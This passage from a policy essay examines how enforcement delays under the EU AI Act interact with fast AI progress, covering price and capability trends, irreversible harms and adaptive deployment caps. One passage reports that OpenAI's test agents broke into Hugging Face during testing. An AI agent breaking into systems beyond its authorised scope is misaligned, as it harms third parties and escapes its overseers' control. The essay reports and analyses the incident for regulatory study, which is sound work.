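Lawmakers have staged deadlines in two ways. REACH staged registration by the quantity of a chemical, and its deadlines held. The AI Act set different dates for different chapters, so that national authorities would exist a year before most duties began. Several governments missed that earlier date with no immediate consequence, and their delay then became one of the reasons for postponing the rules. An earlier deadline for the state is useful only if missing it has consequences for the state, or at least triggers a fallback such as temporary rules from the Commission.

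Regulators may not enforce a law even if their powers start when its duties do. European privacy regulators could fine websites from the first day of the GDPR but took years to do so. Staff and political will seem to matter more than the date the powers begin. A late start still limits a regulator, though. The AI Office could not compel firms to hand over documents during the first year of the rules for AI models. Lawmakers could let a regulator demand information at once and delay only the fines, which would cost firms little.

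The Commission proposed tying the start date to the standards, but this has never really been tested because Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The 2023 device extension gave relief only to firms that took a required step. The wave of applications that followed is better evidence for that condition than any available for a moving start date, though the extension did nothing to shorten the queue.

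Time limits on cases are becoming the EU's preferred remedy for delay, with new ones for privacy regulators and notified bodies from 2027. Experience elsewhere suggests the gains will be modest. REACH gives the Commission three months to prepare a draft decision, but on average it took far longer. Time limits need more care for notified bodies than for privacy regulators, because a rushed certificate can put a faulty implant into a patient, whereas a privacy regulator's draft fine is reviewed by other regulators. The pauses built into the new limits lower that risk.

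Regulators can also commit themselves to a deadline. Mastrodimos argues that they do this partly to convince firms that they will enforce a rule, so that firms comply without being pursued. The French privacy regulator's deadline for cookies seems to have worked in a similar way.

Officials rarely face penalties for being late. In the US, people who would benefit from an overdue rule can sue, and judges have set new deadlines for agencies that were years behind. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* notes that Congress can also write penalties for the agency into the statute when timing matters most. Among the EU laws compared here, the new GDPR procedure comes closest to penalizing delay, because a lead authority that overruns its extended limit can lose some control of an urgent case.

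## Does the speed of AI progress make the delay decisive?

Time limits for officials can shorten a delay by months, but AI models change a great deal within months. A delay is decisive if the outcome would have been materially different had regulators enforced the duties from the day lawmakers adopted them. Rapid technical change makes a delay decisive only if earlier enforcement would also have changed what firms did. MiFID II's caps on dark trading started ten weeks late, but they had so little effect on investors that an earlier start would hardly have mattered. The GDPR's delay comes closer to being decisive, because websites cut vendors when they expected penalties. If regulators had started fining websites in 2018, the number of vendors would probably have stayed lower.

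### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Lawyers call the gap between slow lawmaking and fast technology the pacing problem. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains that the problem leaves lawmakers to choose between "reckless action", taken without enough facts, and "paralysis". Much of the slowness comes from procedure. American agencies must support each new rule with cost analyses and prepare to defend it in court, so rules take years to write and agencies avoid reopening them.

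An old law can also come to cover situations its drafters did not foresee. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish people who hacked into government computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act also forbade people to exceed their authorised access, so once offices had computers, an employee who checked private email against company policy was arguably breaking federal law. Lower courts disagreed for years about what the wording meant, and the Supreme Court did not adopt a narrow reading until 2021.

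In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but lawmakers still wouldn't know early on what harm a technology will do.

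The AI Act shows how hard it is to write rules before a technology has developed, and to apply them once people depend on it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations. By December 2027, when the rules for hiring software are due to apply, many employers will have built their recruitment around it.

### How far AI moves in 40 months

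The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months before that date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI measured how fast AI's price changes over such periods. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a PhD-level science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

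On average, the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year. If that continued, the price would fall over m months by a factor of

13^(m/12),

which is 13 after 12 months, about 170 after 24 and about 5,000 after 40.

The 40-month figure is a shaky extrapolation. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the trend since 2023, so the projection covers about as long a period as the data behind it. The price of any one score also falls more slowly as time passes, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. If the decline slows steadily over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold a year, a score first reached in August 2024 would be about 2,800 times cheaper by December 2027, while one that was already two years old in August 2024 would be only about 170 times cheaper.

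Buyers have seen much smaller savings. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changes that estimate substantially, by 0.49 log points. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether, because newer models reason at length before they answer and the extra text cancelled the savings from cheaper text.

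Risk also does not rise in proportion as AI gets cheaper. A hiring tool that costs a thousandth as much to run is not a thousand times as likely to reject somebody unfairly. A lower price matters because it lets many more people use an ability, including people who would misuse it, and lets companies run AI agents in great numbers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that, at the upper bound, nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

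### Longer tasks, and doubts about the measure

The non-profit METR measures ability instead of price. It gives models tasks that human experts have also attempted, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the experts needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish much faster than people.

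METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double about 11 times in forty months.

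| Measure, if the recent rate continued | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest price of a given benchmark score | Falls 13-fold | 170-fold | 5,000-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality | Fall 2-fold | 4-fold | 11-fold | Zhu |
| Price per completed task | No fall | No fall | No fall | Zhu |
| Length of task a model can complete | Grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold | Faisal |

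Estimates of the time horizon's growth rate are more reliable than estimates of its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizon estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size shifts the date on which models reach a given level by only about four months.

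A more serious criticism is that the tests may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's method with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. At METR's pace of growth, real work would lag the projections by about a year and a half, so most of the growth over 40 months would still reach real work before the high-risk rules apply. However, Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would reduce that share.

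Other tests support part of this criticism. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. METR itself found that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but training is much harder when success is vaguely defined or slow to appear.

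But forecasters have also underestimated AI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already seemed much too low. A lawmaker who sets an enforcement date three years ahead has to guess how AI will develop over that time, when a specialist's forecast for a single year looked wrong within two months.

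### Whether harm arrives before enforcement

Fast progress makes a delay decisive only if serious harm occurs before enforcement begins and is hard to undo. The case is stronger if the law's tests go out of date and regulators learn more slowly than the companies they supervise.

In June 2026 the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo argued in *Technology Speed Limits* that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Some weeks later, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far from the catastrophe the letter's signatories feared, but it shows how quickly a reasonable judgement about AI can become outdated.

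Earlier enforcement might not have prevented it. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model in testing, so fines might not have applied even if enforcement had begun in 2024. California's law was in force at the time, but officials decided it did not require a report. The wording of these laws therefore mattered at least as much as the delay. Still, a company that had already faced an EU investigation might have contained its agents more carefully.

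The postponed high-risk rules offer a clearer example of harm during the wait. A job applicant rejected by a biased program in early 2027 gains nothing from a rule that applies only from that December. That would be true even if the technology never improved, so the speed of progress doesn't cause the harm. But it does increase the harm, because more employers use these programs as they get better and cheaper, before anyone has to check them for bias.

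Voluntary promises fill part of the gap before enforcement. Most large developers of general-purpose models signed the EU's Code of Practice, and they had published safety frameworks before any law required them. But the Code does not cover hiring or credit software, which lawmakers gave the longest delay. The promises are also least reliable when a company has the most to hide, as the AI Office found when OpenAI and Anthropic gave it too little information about their incidents.

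Dickinson would add that general law already fills the gap. Courts can apply negligence, fraud and contract law to any new machine, and he thinks rushed special rules mostly protect large incumbents. European discrimination law and the GDPR also protect job applicants. However, Dickinson's own example weakens his argument, because the courts took 35 years to settle what a few words in the computer fraud law meant. Courts also start work on a question only after somebody has been harmed and sued.

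### Whether anyone can undo the harm

Regulators can order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but they cannot recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. The best open models that run on a consumer's graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If that lag holds, abilities that only the leading companies had in late 2026 will be available on home computers by the time the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

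On the other hand, developers replace their models within months, so grandfathering should do less damage than it did with coal plants.

That reassurance applies much less to dangerous abilities than to products. If a downloaded model can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers, it can still do so after its developer has released better ones. Some hospitals may have fixed those weaknesses by then, perhaps using the better models, but not all will have. Widely used software is also hard to remove. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters, for example, cannot return to its old method in a week.

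A delay could therefore most easily prove decisive when a developer releases a model's weights. If a developer had published the weights of a dangerous model in the winter of 2025, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone or order a recall, no later penalty could have brought them back. The AI Act does not forbid open release, but it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks first. A credible threat of a fine could have made such a developer withhold the weights or add safeguards.

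### Whether legal tests go out of date

Dickinson, drawing on Kaplow's work, distinguishes precise rules from broad standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because officials must decide everything in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because a court must decide what they mean in each case. Rules suit stable technologies, but when a technology changes fast, they take much more work because officials have to keep rewriting them.

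The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is a rule of this sort. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would be above the threshold. A year later, developers could build an equally capable one with about 0.7 × 10²⁵ and avoid the presumption of systemic risk. Meanwhile, as companies spend more on training, models that no longer stand out also exceed the threshold. Outsiders have trouble counting the models above it, because the Act does not oblige companies to publish how much computation they used.

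Lawmakers anticipated some of this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law and designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Both steps depend on the Commission noticing the model in time.

A duty to assess risk goes out of date much more slowly. From December 2027, public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems must assess how a system affects people's rights before they start using it, and update the assessment if relevant facts change. That duty will be as relevant to a program built in 2030 as to one built in 2024. The Commission is still writing the template for these assessments, and Uuk reports that the Commission will accept comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. The organizations that must do the assessments will therefore have less than eleven months with the final version before the duty begins.

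Broad duties avoid going out of date, but they lengthen the guidance lag, and the tests that CEN and CENELEC write may reflect the systems their experts knew at the time. Faster progress makes both precise rules and the guidance for broad duties go out of date sooner. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by putting the lasting duty in the law and the details in documents that officials can revise quickly. The AI Act mostly does this, but CEN and CENELEC have not produced its standards quickly.

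### Whether regulators learn more slowly than companies

METR's difficulties suggest that even specialists struggle to keep up with AI progress. It needs at least one to two weeks to test a model on its standard tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026 it had published no result for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It had to build harder tasks, which took until November. Regulators who rely on such tests face the same delay, and then need time to decide what the results mean in law.

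Cheaper AI should help regulators too. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, a fixed budget pays for 13 times as many automated tests the following year. But people still have to design the tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to invent new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Expert judgement remains the scarce resource, and the AI Office's safety team has a few dozen people.

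Regulators are tracking AI progress. According to Uuk, the AI Office briefed its advisory forum in November 2026 on recent changes in AI capabilities, on incidents and on the automation of AI research. But the Office learned much of what it knows about the summer's incidents by asking the companies, and it has little means of checking their answers. A regulator that depends on companies for its information will usually learn later than they do, even if it hires skilled staff.

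### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

If speed makes delay most dangerous when a company takes an irreversible step, lawmakers could limit how quickly companies take such steps. Koh and Sanguanmoo provide a theoretical basis for such limits. In their model, a technology has a level that can only rise, such as how widely a company has deployed it. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn more as the company scales it up and as side effects appear over time. Scaling up risks spreading something harmful, while waiting postpones the benefits.

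The company gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, so it wants to move faster than society would. It also knows more than the regulator.

An example with invented numbers shows why pace matters. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe. Each deployed unit brings society a benefit of 1 a year if the technology is safe and a loss of 3 a year if it is not, so society's expected gain per unit is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 a year. The company receives the full benefit but bears only a third of the loss, so its expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 a year. Deploying at least one unit for a year reveals whether the technology is safe, but nobody can withdraw a unit once it is in use.

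| Plan | Units in year 1 | Units in year 2 | Society's expected total | Company's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Half speed, then decide | 1 | 2 if safe, 1 if not | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Wait, learning nothing | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Society does best at half speed, because a bad result then leaves one harmful unit in use instead of two, but the company prefers full speed. A cap of one unit in the first year produces the result that is best for society.

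Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap, adjusted as the regulator learns, gives the best guaranteed result however the company learns and however strongly it favours speed, as long as it favours speed more than society does. The cap stops the company from going faster but lets it go slower. A company that goes slower has probably seen a warning or expects one, and society should welcome that caution because the company is normally too bold.

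Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with the best guarantee, only the adaptive cap is a plan the regulator will still want to follow later. A regulator may want to abandon other plans after announcing them, and companies that foresee this will act accordingly, as generators did when they doubted that the mercury rule would survive. In the example, a regulator that learns after a year that the technology is safe wants to raise the cap, and one that learns the opposite wants to keep it. Both choices follow the plan, so companies don't have to rely on a promise. A start date fixed years ahead lacks this property, and lawmakers moved the dates for MiFID II and the AI Act when they became inconvenient.

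In the model, legal rules and safety research can also gradually make a harmful technology safe. If this is harder once the technology is widespread, deploying it slowly has the second benefit of leaving more time for this work. This is the part of the theory closest to the administrative lag, because the cap holds back deployment while officials write the rules.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the earlier version of their work, shows that a steady tax on research can fail badly without a firm limit. Each year without a disaster makes the company slightly more optimistic, so it continues past the point where society, with the same information, would stop. The better policy resembles a regulatory sandbox in which companies may experiment freely up to a hard limit. That limit should move only when the regulator itself learns something, so a regulator with few experts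 would have to leave it unchanged or change it without enough information.

The theory is weak in practice because it leaves out most of what delays real enforcement. It assumes that the regulator can always see the technology's level and can impose a prohibitive penalty at once. But the AI Office had to wait a year for its power to fine, and most of the Irish regulator's fines remain unpaid. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. A cap also needs a quantity that officials can measure, and the obvious one, training computation, has the problems described above.

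### Proposals to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has become the most prominent advocate of slowing AI down so that protections can catch up. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argues that companies should improve their models more slowly and use the extra time well. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. In November, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which raised fears that models would soon improve themselves with little human help.

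Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the idea into principles for legislation. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), evaluators would also work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Amodei suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

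A 90-day wait is very short compared with the lags in EU law. At the current pace measured by METR, the length of task that models can complete would less than double in that time. A testing group that needs two weeks per model could finish comfortably, but the EU took about a year to move its first AI standard from public consultation to official use. The wait would therefore give evaluators time to examine each model and the government time to block it, but it would not let ordinary legislation catch up. It would help only if someone already had the power to block a model.

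Critics question who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the first essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition leads to the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Dickinson similarly warns that large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

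The suspicion is reasonable, but a limit on the most advanced models would be an odd way to protect a lead because it would bind the leader first. Expensive testing rules are more likely to protect a lead, because they burden newcomers most. Legislation with outside evaluators addresses Karpf's concern better than a voluntary slowdown would, provided the evaluators don't depend on the companies for their income. Mowshowitz, who takes the risks of AI very seriously, objects instead that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

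A limit in one country may also move the race elsewhere. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that EU leaders renewed their push for a global AI agreement after the American midterm elections in November 2026. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen acknowledged that an agreement would take time. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and write it into national law before anyone could enforce it, so the administrative lag would probably last years.
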